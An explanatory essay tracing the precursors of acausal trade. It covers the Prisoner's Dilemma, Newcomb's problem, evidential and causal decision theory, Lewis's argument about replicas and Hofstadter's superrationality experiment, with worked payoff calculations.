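# Subjunctive Reciprocity, Superrationality and Other Precursors of Acausal Trade Before 2009

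## What is acausal trade, and what would count as an early form of it?

Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. "Acausal" refers to this lack of causal contact, which means the partners cannot send messages, deliver payment or punish cheating. The term comes from online discussions from 2009 onward, but several of the ideas behind it are older. By the 1970s philosophers were arguing over whether you should cooperate with someone who reasons as you do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named that kind of reasoning superrationality in 1983, and in 2006 the computer scientist Gary Drescher used a related idea as a basis for ethics. All of them drew on two puzzles, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

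### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with two accomplices held in separate cells, where a prosecutor makes them both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. They cannot talk to each other, and the game is played only once, so neither can reciprocate in a later round.

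Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the accomplice, not the police) and confessing as defecting. Game theorists write the payoffs with four letters, your own payoff first in each cell:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R, R | S, T |
| **You defect** | T, S | P, P |

A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S, where R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation to defect against a cooperator, and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. Defecting gets you T instead of R if the other player cooperates, and P instead of S if they defect. Because defecting does better whatever the other player does, it dominates cooperating, and a player who follows the principle of dominance will choose it. Two players who follow that principle end up with P each when they could have had R.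 To reason this way, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and nothing about how the other thinks.

Trade has the same structure. In the encyclopedia's second story, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must either keep their cap or give it away. Suppose each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k greater than 1. If both keep, each has V (P); if they swap, each has kV (R). Someone who gives and gets nothing has 0 (S), and someone who keeps and also receives has V + kV (T). The payoffs therefore have the required order, T > R > P > S. Ordinary traders can avoid the outcome where both keep their caps by handing goods over at the same moment, signing contracts, or refusing to deal again with a cheat, all of which require contact.

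### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the second puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in a 1969 essay. Nozick restated it in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a guest piece for Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The being has already made its prediction, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would leave the other box behind.

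The argument for taking both boxes is again dominance. The million is either there or not, and nothing you do now will change that. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not, so you are $1,000 better off either way.

The argument for taking one box weighs each outcome by its probability given your choice. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,001,000 plus 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner worked out that one-boxing has the higher expected value as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

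Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

The split reflects two general theories of rational choice. According to evidential decision theory, you should judge an act by how good the world is likely to be, given that you perform it. According to causal decision theory, you should judge an act by what it brings about. Gallow, reviewing *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, gives both as sums over the possible states of the world S that your act A does not influence. The evidential theorist maximises the sum of Pr(S | A) × V(S & A), where V is the value of the outcome, and the causal theorist maximises the sum of Pr(S) × V(S & A). The sums differ only in that the evidential theorist lets your act change the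 probability you give to S, even though the act does not influence S. On the usual reading, evidential decision theory favours taking one box and causal decision theory favours taking two, although Gallow warns that almost everything about the problem is in dispute, including what the problem is.

### A trade without contact

Two hypothetical civilizations are so far apart that no signal from either will ever reach the other. One cares about animal welfare, but its own animals already live about as well as they can, and it has metal to spare. The other cares about beautiful paperclips. It is short of metal but has many animals that it could easily treat kindly. The two goods, animal welfare and paperclips, come from *Acausal normalcy* (2023), where the mathematician Andrew Critch uses them to show how two parties with no causal channel might still have something to offer each other.

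Suppose helping uses up 1 unit of what the helper values and gives the other side 10. If both civilizations help, each gains 9 (R), and if neither does, each gains 0 (P). If only one helps, it loses 1 (S) and the other gains 10 (T). Because T > R > P > S, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they have no way to trade directly.

Now suppose that each civilization can predict fairly reliably what the other will decide, and that each will help if, and only if, it predicts that the other will help. The animal lovers can reason that if they make the paperclips, the paperclip lovers have probably foreseen it and will look after their animals. If they don't, the paperclip lovers have probably foreseen that too and will do nothing. If p is the chance that the prediction is right, helping is worth 10p − 1 and withholding help is worth 10(1 − p), so helping is better when p is above 0.55. At p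 = 0.9, helping is worth 8 and withholding is worth 1. The paperclip lovers can reason the same way, so both civilizations help, although neither ever sees the result.

For any benefit b and cost c, the break-even accuracy is ½ + c/(2b). With Newcomb's sums, a benefit of $1,000,000 and a cost of $1,000, this gives the 50.05% that Gardner's readers found. The figures match because each civilization is in the position of the person choosing boxes, and helping is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind. But each civilization is also a predictor and, unlike Newcomb's, which has no stake in the outcome, it has a choice to make and something to gain from it.

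The case for two-boxing also carries over. Why not let the others do their part and keep the metal? *Acausal Trade*, the reference article on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion took place, gives the usual reply that a good enough predictor would have foreseen the last-minute change of heart too. That is true, but it won't persuade a committed two-boxer. As Nozick pointed out to Gardner's readers, people who take both boxes fully expect to get only $1,000 and still think it is the right choice.

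Another doubt is whether anyone could care about a place they will never see. According to LessWrong, people already do, since they mind the suffering of strangers in distant countries and even of people long dead. Not every agent will share that concern, and one that cares only about its own surroundings has nothing to gain from this kind of trade.

### Six requirements

The paperclip bargain depends on six things, some of which the story simply granted:

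1. a link between the two decisions that does not run through causation;
2. a reason to act on that link;
3. a response that depends on the partner's choice, so that refusal is met with refusal;
4. partners with different goals and different minds;
5. partners whose existence and wishes must be inferred;
6. a way to settle the terms.

Nozick used an example to show that a choice can be linked to an outcome without the link being a reason to make that choice. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing baseball would be evidence that he does not carry the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason. The son's choice is linked to the disease, but the link gives him no reason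 to give up the career he wants. Anyone who defends acausal trade has to explain why the paperclip makers are not making the same mistake.

Causal decision theorists have a partial way out of Newcomb's problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, while still holding that one-boxing itself is irrational. Cultivating the disposition helps because it causes the prediction. This approach does not help civilizations that never interact, because nothing either does to its own character will have a causal effect on the other.

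Resemblance does not guarantee a link either. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes would-be embezzlers, such as Alice and Sue, who are paired at random from a population. If Alice knows what fraction of that population cooperates, and knows that each member chooses independently, then her own choice gives her no new evidence about Sue's. Sue may be a passable model of Alice, but she is an equally good model of any other embezzler of the same type. On this view, a prediction has to be about you in particular, which is a stricter standard than being the same sort of person.

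*Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), a blog post, describes someone who leaves an apple in a certain spot because a distant civilization that values having apples there may give to charity in return. One commenter objected that if the donor gives because it expects the apple, the charity gets its money whether or not the apple ever appears. The objection holds unless the donor's expectation depends on what the apple-giver actually does. Each side could make its help conditional on the other's, but Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes a technical problem with this. If I help only if you help, and you help only if I help, each of us has to finish predicting the other before deciding, and the predictions form a loop. Two exact copies avoid the loop because the same reasoning produces both choices. If one refuses, so does the other,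 but neither is responding to the other.

Writers disagree about whether copies can trade. Armstrong's (2019) *"Fully" acausal trade* gives a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of yourself as a standard example, and reserves "fully" for cases where the two also won't meet afterwards. LessWrong places acausal trade one step beyond Hofstadter and Drescher because the partners need not be alike or want the same things. Oesterheld treats superrationality as a special case in which similarity links the agents and they do not need to model each other. Counting copies as trading partners is harmless as terminology, but it is too weak a test of early work because almost any argument about twins would pass. Differences in goals also matter because, in the game-theoretic model in Treutlein's (2023) *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, agents who are certain that everyone else shares their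 values and circumstances have nothing to gain from trade.

In the story, each civilization also knew that the other existed. If they are unsure, and q is the chance that the partner exists, helping beats withholding only if q(2p − 1)b is greater than c. With the earlier numbers and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, q has to be above one in eight. Doubt can reduce the gains from trade more than this suggests, because doubtful partners may also give less. In one of Treutlein's examples, where resources have diminishing returns that follow a square root, the gains fall roughly with the square of each side's belief in the other. With logarithmic returns, they fall more slowly.

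An acausal trader also needs to know what a potential partner wants, not just that the partner exists. Another commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argued that for any partner you can imagine, there are any number of rivals who want something else, much as many different gods might reward belief in Pascal's wager. If paperclip haters are as common as paperclip lovers, and as ready to respond, the expected benefit cancels out. LessWrong advises weighting one's efforts by the probability that each partner exists, which is sensible but doesn't explain how to find those probabilities.

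The two sides must also settle on terms. Three batches of paperclips for one round of animal care would leave the animal lovers with a gain of 7 and the paperclip lovers with 29. The reverse bargain would swap those figures. Both deals beat no trade, so the two sides cannot work out which one to carry out just by predicting that the other is willing to trade, and they cannot negotiate. Treutlein suggests that both might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, because its axioms are plausible enough to make it a natural meeting point. But the solution depends on what would happen without a deal, which is unclear when no one actually bargains.

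Few older authors were trying to meet all six requirements. A philosopher asking what two people who reason alike should do doesn't need partners of uncertain existence or a rate of exchange, and leaving them out doesn't weaken the argument. The requirements also come from later writing. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* dates the LessWrong article to March 2012. An early text that fits several requirements may have shaped the later idea, or its author may have started from the same puzzles and reached a similar idea independently. Distinguishing these possibilities requires citations, acknowledgements or testimony from the people involved. LessWrong names Hofstadter and Drescher as background, so its contributors knew of both by the time they wrote, but they may have first got the idea elsewhere.

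## How did Newcomb's problem become an argument for cooperating with a similar reasoner?

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem began in different fields. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with the structure of the dilemma in 1950, as part of the RAND Corporation's work on game theory and nuclear strategy. Newcomb's problem reached philosophers through Nozick's 1969 essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. The two principles, dominance and expected utility, lead to opposite choices about the boxes. The *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality* explains that most philosophers at the time knew expected utility in Richard Jeffrey's evidential version.

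### Nozick's twins

Nozick's essay also described the same conflict in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twin brothers. The twins either both carry or both lack a gene that inclines people to defect, which is the dominant action. A brother who defects therefore has evidence that they both carry the gene and that his twin will also defect.

This evidence can be strong. Suppose half of all twin pairs have the gene, people with it defect 90% of the time, and people without it cooperate 90% of the time. A brother who defects is 90% likely to have the gene. The chance that his twin also defects is slightly lower, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, because people do not always act on their genes. (Nozick made this point in a note, without the figures.) Likewise, a brother who cooperates can be 82% confident that his twin cooperates.

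Nozick did not think this gave either brother a reason to cooperate. He thought Jeffrey's method goes wrong when an act is evidence for a state of the world that it does not influence, and each brother's choice is evidence of the other's without influencing it. A brother who cooperated for this reason would be like the son who would give up scholarship to get good news about his genes.

But the same may be true of Newcomb's problem, where so many people want to take one box. Nozick observed that your choice and the predictor's prediction both depend partly on the state you were in beforehand. The predictor has read that state, and the twin shares it. Nozick thought that people might be unable to shake the feeling that they influence the contents of the box, even if they accept that they don't, and he tried to explain why.

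### Giving the predictor something to gain

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, connected the two puzzles through their payoffs. Someone choosing boxes can end up with $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 or nothing. If taking one box and predicting one box both count as cooperating, these amounts correspond, in order, to the Prisoner's Dilemma's temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs (T, R, P and S). The predictor normally has no payoffs. Giving it the chooser's payoffs with the roles reversed produces a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Brams called a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem.

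He also used a proposal by the political scientist John Ferejohn for reconciling dominance with expected utility. It works by dividing up the possibilities differently. Instead of asking whether the million is in the box, you ask whether the prediction is right. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the equivalent question is whether the other player does the same as you:

| | The other does the same | The other does the opposite |
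|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R | S |
| **You defect** | P | T |

Cooperating is better if the two players' choices match and defecting is better if they differ, so neither dominates when the columns are labelled this way. But relabelling the columns cannot settle which to choose. If the other player cooperates with probability q whatever you do, the chance of a match is q when you cooperate and 1 − q when you defect. Unless q is exactly one half, the chance of a match therefore depends on your choice, even though the other player's choice does not. Nozick had pointed out this complication when he considered the same relabelling of Newcomb's problem.

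Brams then let both players predict, treating one as a leader and the other as a follower. Suppose the follower will cooperate if it predicts that the leader will, and defect otherwise. The leader is then in the same position as someone choosing boxes in Newcomb's problem, and cooperating has the higher expected utility if the follower predicts well enough. This result agrees with metagame theory, a branch of game theory in which players choose policies for responding to each other's choices. Brams offered his analysis as a way to think about arms races and the overuse of shared resources.

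In Brams's version, unlike Nozick's case of the twins, one player's response depends on the other's choice. Dividing the roles also avoids the loop in which each player has to finish predicting the other before deciding. The difficulty is explaining where the predictions come from. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a 1983 chapter, Brams conceded that it might be unreasonable to credit both a superior being and its human opponent with predictive ability. He found it quite reasonable to credit the superpowers with it, given their intelligence services and reconnaissance satellites. But a country that photographs its rival's missile sites is in causal contact with the rival and can also respond to what it sees.

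### Lewis's replicas

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that the resemblance between two prisoners could itself take the place of the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

His two prisoners sit apart, and each may take $1,000 from a transparent box. If you leave your thousand, you get nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner gets $1 million in an opaque box. If they leave theirs, you get the million. Your own payoff comes first in each cell:

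| | The other leaves the thousand | The other takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| **You leave the thousand** | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| **You take the thousand** | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is also a decision in which you have a thousand for the taking and may get a million that nothing you do now can affect. Newcomb's problem shares both features. The remaining difference is the condition for getting the million, and Lewis removed it by restating the condition several times. You get your million if and only if:

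1. someone predicts that you will leave your thousand;
2. a process that could support such a prediction comes out that way;
3. a replica of you, in a replica of your predicament, leaves its thousand;
4. the other prisoner leaves theirs.

Unlike the first condition, the second does not require anyone to predict your choice. In Newcomb's story, the million is already in the box, or not, while you deliberate, but this timing only ensures that your choice has no effect on the prediction. A prediction made at the same moment or afterwards would work equally well, provided you could not affect it. Nobody has to form a belief about you either, since a computer could run the process and trigger a machine that puts the money in the box.

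Simulation is the obvious way to predict your choice, and it leads to the third condition. A predictor could build a copy of you, give it the same choice and watch what it does. The copy could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, but Lewis also allowed a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, so long as its workings correspond to yours. Even if no one looks at the copy, its decision could still be used to predict yours.

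The last step matters most for cooperation because the easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner. That person is probably not a very exact replica, so the argument depends on how exact a replica has to be.

### How much similarity is enough?

Let p be the chance that the other player chooses as you do, and suppose for now that it is the same whichever way you choose. If you cooperate, you get R with probability p and S otherwise. If you defect, you get P with probability p and T otherwise. Cooperating has the higher conditional expected value when

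pR + (1 − p)S > pP + (1 − p)T.

Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in 1 − p on the other gives p(R − P) > (1 − p)(T − S), and so

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

R − P is what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting. T − S is the difference between the payoff for exploiting the other player and the payoff for being exploited. Because T is larger than R and S is smaller than P, T − S is always larger than R − P, so the threshold is always above one half.

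| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | T − S | R − P | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 | 5/7, about 0.714 |
| 100, 99, 1, 0 | 100 | 98 | 100/198, about 0.505 |
| Lewis's prisoners, in dollars | 1,001,000 | 999,000 | 0.5005 |

Hofstadter used the first set of payoffs in his 1983 experiment, and with them the argument for cooperating requires a good deal of similarity between the players. With the second set, your partner only has to match your choice slightly more often than a coin toss would. The figure for the prisoners is the same as for Newcomb's problem because the amounts of money are the same.

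Lewis obtained his figure in a slightly different way, which allows for a partner who is easier to predict in one direction than in the other. Let a be the chance that the other prisoner takes the thousand, given that you take yours, and let b be the chance that they leave it, given that you leave yours. Leaving your thousand is worth b × $1,000,000. Taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − a) × $1,000,000. If r is the ratio of the thousand to the million, leaving is better when a + b − 1 is greater than r, that is, when the average of a and b is greater than (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 when r is 0.001. If a second thousand or a second million means less to you than the first, r is instead the ratio of what the sums are worth to you, which may be somewhat higher.

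The quantity a + b − 1 is the other player's chance of cooperating if you cooperate, minus their chance of cooperating if you defect. It measures how strongly your choice is evidence about theirs, and for these prisoners it only has to exceed one in a thousand for cooperating to have the higher expected value. Suppose the other prisoner leaves the thousand 20% of the time when you leave yours and 10% of the time when you take yours. They will probably take it either way, but your expected payoff is $200,000 if you leave your thousand and $101,000 if you take it, so an evidential decision theorist would leave it.

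A partner's general tendency to cooperate gives you no reason to cooperate. If the other prisoner leaves the thousand 90% of the time whether or not you take yours, taking yours is better by $1,000. The argument for cooperating requires the two players' choices to vary together, though people often speak of "similar" players as if a shared tendency to cooperate were enough.

The simple average works for the prisoners because taking the thousand gains you $1,000 whatever the other prisoner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains you 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the two kinds of reliability no longer count equally. If your partner matches your defection 90% of the time and your cooperation 50% of the time, the expected payoff is 1.5 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. If the percentages are swapped, it is 2.7 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, although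 the average reliability is 70% in both cases.

### Why Lewis took the thousand

Lewis showed that the argument for cooperating needs very little similarity between the prisoners to work on its own terms, but he rejected the argument. He would take the thousand however alike the two prisoners were, even if he were certain they would decide alike. His choice would not affect whether the other prisoner took their thousand, so he would be $1,000 better off taking his than leaving it.

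His conclusion is therefore conditional. If you take one box because people who do so usually get the million, you should also cooperate with a partner who is enough like you, because people who do so usually have partners who cooperate too. If you take both boxes because you can't influence whether the million is there, you should defect. The argument doesn't establish which choice is right, so it could serve both people who favoured one box, as Drescher later did, and people who wanted to use the Prisoner's Dilemma to discredit one-boxing.

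Lewis hoped to keep people from dismissing Newcomb's problem as too silly to matter, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life. Gallow mentions voting as an everyday case with more than two players. Going to the polls is some evidence that other people like you are going too, and so that your candidate will win, although your own vote is very unlikely to change the result.

### Evidence without influence

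The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had already made the causal theorist's case against counting such evidence in a May 1972 letter to Lewis, published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1980). He proposed replacing the probability of an outcome given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen." He argued that your act may be a sign of a desirable state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich" would treat such a sign as a reason to act.

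In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let q be your probability that the other player cooperates. On the causal view, q is the same whichever act you are evaluating, so defecting beats cooperating by q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S). This is positive because T > R and P > S. If T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, it equals 1 + q. The players' similarity affects this calculation only by helping you estimate q.

Two-boxers expect to miss the million, but Stalnaker did not think they should regret their choice for this reason, because choosing differently would have changed the odds of a fair bet on what the box contained but not the contents themselves. A prisoner who has just defected against a near-replica could make the same argument about the other prisoner's decision.

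In the standard example, smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers only because a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer. (In reality, smoking does cause cancer.) Giving up smoking would then be like choosing baseball in Nozick's story. Stalnaker imagined a man who thinks the gene and smoking itself are equally likely to explain the difference in cancer rates. As an illustration, suppose that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer, and that he enjoys smoking enough to accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk. If he attributes the whole 15-point gap to smoking, he should give up. But if there is only an even chance that smoking is responsible for the gap, he should expect it to add 7.5 points to his risk, so he should continue. It is hard to find fault with the second calculation, and the twins' gene seems to play the same role as the smoker's.

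Some defenders of evidential decision theory reply that their theory does not imply that the smoker should quit. If the gene works by producing a craving, the smoker can notice the craving before deciding. The craving is already evidence of the gene, and choosing to smoke adds no more. Gallow credits this "tickle defence" of the evidential theory to Eells. Nozick had admitted a similar point in a 1969 note, that the son's preference for scholarship should be as strong a sign of the gene as his choosing it.

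But the defence also applies to the twins. With the invented figures from before and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a brother who doesn't know whether he has the gene expects 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting. Suppose he then learns by introspection that he lacks it. His twin must lack it too, and will cooperate 90% of the time whatever he does. Cooperating is now worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6. Once he knows he lacks the gene, his choice tells him nothing more about his twin's, so the evidential theorist defects too. Gallow reports that José Luis Bermúdez draws a similar conclusion about realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. In Bermúdez's view, people can usually learn enough about what the predictor saw before they choose, so their choice gives them no further evidence about the prediction and the two theories agree.

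So a defence that saves evidential decision theory from the smoking example may undermine its argument for cooperation, unless introspection misses something that the two players share. *Impartiality and causal decision theory* discusses agents who sometimes fail to carry out their own choices. If such slips do not depend only on an agent's beliefs, desires and deliberation, then knowing all of those will not remove the correlation between one prisoner's act and the other's. But this remaining correlation does little to support cooperation, since few people would want to cooperate on the grounds that they and their partner might slip in the same direction.

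The case for cooperation is stronger when two agents share the reasoning itself, right up to the final decision. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, where the other half contains a perfect double of himself. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double is bound to do the same, so he can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing". He accepts that it is not true causation, but thinks it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done, and is surprised that Lewis was not persuaded by his own points.

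A smoker can have the smoking gene and still give up, but Leslie cannot throw the stone while his double holds back. That makes it more natural for Leslie to treat the double's act as something he settles by deciding. This would not persuade Lewis, who had already said that certainty made no difference to him. The argument also requires a perfect double. If your partner matches you only 60% of the time, your choice does not ensure theirs, and the argument has to rely on expected value, where the causal theorist's objection applies.

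Gallow describes another approach, from Huw Price and Yang Liu, on which facts about causation rest on facts about what it would be rational to do to get what you want. If leaving the thousand is an effective way to get the million, then it causes the million to be there, and causal decision theory should recommend it. Applied to two prisoners, this view would make the link between them an unusual kind of causation. Cooperation would then be rational by the causal theorist's own standard, but many causal theorists reject the theory of causation this requires.

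### Are they really the same problem?

Badici (2023) calls Lewis's claim the one-problem thesis, and several philosophers have disputed it. In *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, Woodward (2006) rejects even the weaker claim that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, takes a middle position: only some prisoners' dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems, and only some Newcomb problems are prisoners' dilemmas. If two strangers' choices tell them nothing about each other, for example, evidential and causal theorists both defect, whereas they disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem. Lewis acknowledged this in a note, though he thought one might still call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem.

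Whether Newcomb's problem is also a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what the predictor wants. A predictor that only wants to be right has no dominant move, since its best prediction depends on your choice. To be a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it would have to do better by predicting two boxes whatever you did, yet prefer correctly predicting one box to correctly predicting two. A predictor that paid the million out of its own pocket, and somehow gained more than a million when you left the thousand behind, would meet both conditions, but Newcomb's problem doesn't include such a predictor.

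In a 2013 paper, Bermúdez found a conflict in what the players have to believe. The more confident you are that your partner will choose as you do, the less you need to consider the outcomes where one cooperates and the other defects. If you are completely confident, only R and P are left, and choosing between them is not a dilemma. The objection has some force against perfect replicas, but much less against the imperfect ones that Lewis mostly had in mind, because at a threshold of 0.5005 all four outcomes are still realistic possibilities. A causal theorist will also say that, even with a perfect match, you would have got T by defecting.

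*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) accepts that one can model Newcomb's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma and uses standard results from game theory to explain why both answers seem attractive. You should take both boxes in a single round, but only one if the game repeats indefinitely. Some of the intuition in favour of one box may well come from the repeated game. This argument gives partners who will never meet no reason to cooperate, because cooperation in a repeated game depends on each player seeing what the other did in the previous round.

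For the argument about similar reasoners, it is enough that some Prisoner's Dilemmas share the feature that divides people over Newcomb's problem, which is that your choice tells you about your partner's choice but cannot affect it. The two problems need not be identical. The literature of the 1970s described this non-causal link between decisions and gave a way to calculate how strong it has to be. People still disagreed about whether the link is a reason to act, as much as they did about Newcomb's problem.

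The set-up of each puzzle fixed everything about the partners. Lewis's prisoners know that the other exists, know that the other wants money, and face an exchange of a thousand for a million on terms they had no part in choosing. They also have identical payoffs, which matters because players with different payoffs can follow the same rule and choose differently. Suppose one player's payoffs for defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone are 100, 99, 1 and 0, the other's are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each starts out 60% confident that the other will choose alike. By the evidential calculation, the first should cooperate, with an expected payoff of 59.4 against 40.6 for defecting, and the second should defect, with 2.6 against 1.8 for cooperating. Once they know each other's payoffs they can work this out, so neither can go on believing the 60% figure. Players who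 want different things would need some other way to connect their decisions, and they would have to know what the other wanted before they could use it.

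## What is superrationality, and what happened when Hofstadter tested it?

Lewis showed that the argument for cooperating requires little similarity between the players, but he rejected the argument. Hofstadter accepted a version of it, called it superrationality, and tested it on his friends and on the readers of *Scientific American*, where he wrote a regular column.

Hofstadter came to superrationality from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), he introduced the dilemma as a secret trade. You and a dealer agree to leave bags for each other at separate places in a forest, and you will never deal with each other again. Giving nothing is the dominant choice, as with Bill and Rose's caps. But if you make the exchange every month, you have a reason to be honest. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run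 tournaments in which computer programs played this repeated game, and the winning program cooperated first and then copied the other player's last move.

None of this helps with a single exchange, and Hofstadter could not accept that a rational player would always defect in one. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted the columns of June and September 1983 in which he explained why, and added long postscripts. (Scientific American lists the June column as "The calculus of cooperation is tested through a lottery". In the book it is "Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery".)

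### The letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter sent the same letter to twenty friends. He asked each to telephone him that day with a C or a D, which he would use as their move against each of the other nineteen. For each pairing, the magazine would pay $5 for T, $3 for R, $1 for P and $0 for S. He asked the friends to get as much money as they could for themselves, without caring whether they beat anyone. He also told them not to consult each other or expect to share the winnings later.

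If k of the other nineteen cooperate, you get 3k dollars by cooperating and 5k + (19 − k), or 19 + 4k, by defecting. Defecting therefore pays 19 + k dollars more, whatever k is. But if everyone defects, everyone does badly:

| Number who cooperate | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $57 | – |
| 19 | $54 | $95 |
| 11 | $30 | $63 |
| 0 | – | $19 |

In a postscript to the letter, Hofstadter asked his friends whether they would defect if the others had all sent in their answers a week earlier. He also asked whether they would want to take their answer back if they then found out that the others were still deciding.

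### The argument

He was hoping they would reason like this:

1. A valid argument is valid for everyone. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other.
2. The twenty players face the same problem and rely on reasoning alone. If reasoning dictates an answer, it dictates the same answer to all of them.
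3. So either all rational players will cooperate or all will defect.
4. Each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.
5. Each player prefers $57, so the rational answer is to cooperate.

Hofstadter called the third step the crux. It rules out the outcomes in which one player exploits another, leaving only R and P to compare. Unlike Lewis's calculation, it requires certainty that the players will choose alike, which is why Hofstadter strongly emphasized that they were rational.

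The second step works only if reasoning determines an answer. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician specialising in logic, denied that it did. Wolf called the game a paradox with no rational solution and said he would therefore defect. Hofstadter wanted to know how Wolf could say "therefore" after claiming that logic gave no answer, and never got a reply that satisfied him.

### The sealed envelopes

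You could sum up the argument as "if I choose C, everyone will choose C". Hofstadter admitted that this sounds like a belief in voodoo. He thought it was true but that "choose" was the wrong word, since children work out the answer to a division problem rather than choosing it. He preferred to say that if reasoning leads you to C, it will lead everyone to C, because you are no different from the others as far as rational thinking goes.

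Hofstadter thought you should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already on the table in front of you, in sealed envelopes. He argued that the logic leading you to your answer is connected with the logic that led the others to theirs, so if it compels you to defect, it has already compelled them to do the same. In his view, people who defect because nothing they do now can change the sealed answers are overlooking this connection.

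Suppose the envelopes contain other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. You are about to seal up your own answer, 49, when you check your working and change it to 39. You now expect to find 39 in the other envelopes too, but you don't imagine that the numbers in them changed when yours did. Only your beliefs about them changed. (Whether such a change in your beliefs is a reason to cooperate is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.)

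Hofstadter also argued that hoping to exploit players like yourself is self-defeating. In his example, you and Jane have the same taste in music, and two concerts fall on the same night. You can't bear to miss the first, but you would love to hear about the second from someone who shares your taste, so you hope Jane will go to it. The more her taste resembles yours, the less likely she is to go. If she does go, her taste may not be so close to yours, which would make her report less useful to you. Someone who defects in the hope that equally rational players will cooperate is in a similar position.

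### The recursive definition

The players have to be rational, and they also have to rely on each other's rationality, rely on the others to do the same, and so on. Hofstadter called a group of reasoners related in this way superrational. By his definition, superrational thinkers take into account that they are in a group of superrational thinkers.

The definition contains the word it defines, but Hofstadter did not think this led to an endless regress. He compared it to how physicists treat an electron, whose behaviour depends on photons, which in turn involve further electrons. In nature, the whole cascade is resolved at once. Superrational players can resolve theirs the same way, because they only need to notice that their situation is symmetric and ask which answer would be better for each of them if everyone gave it.

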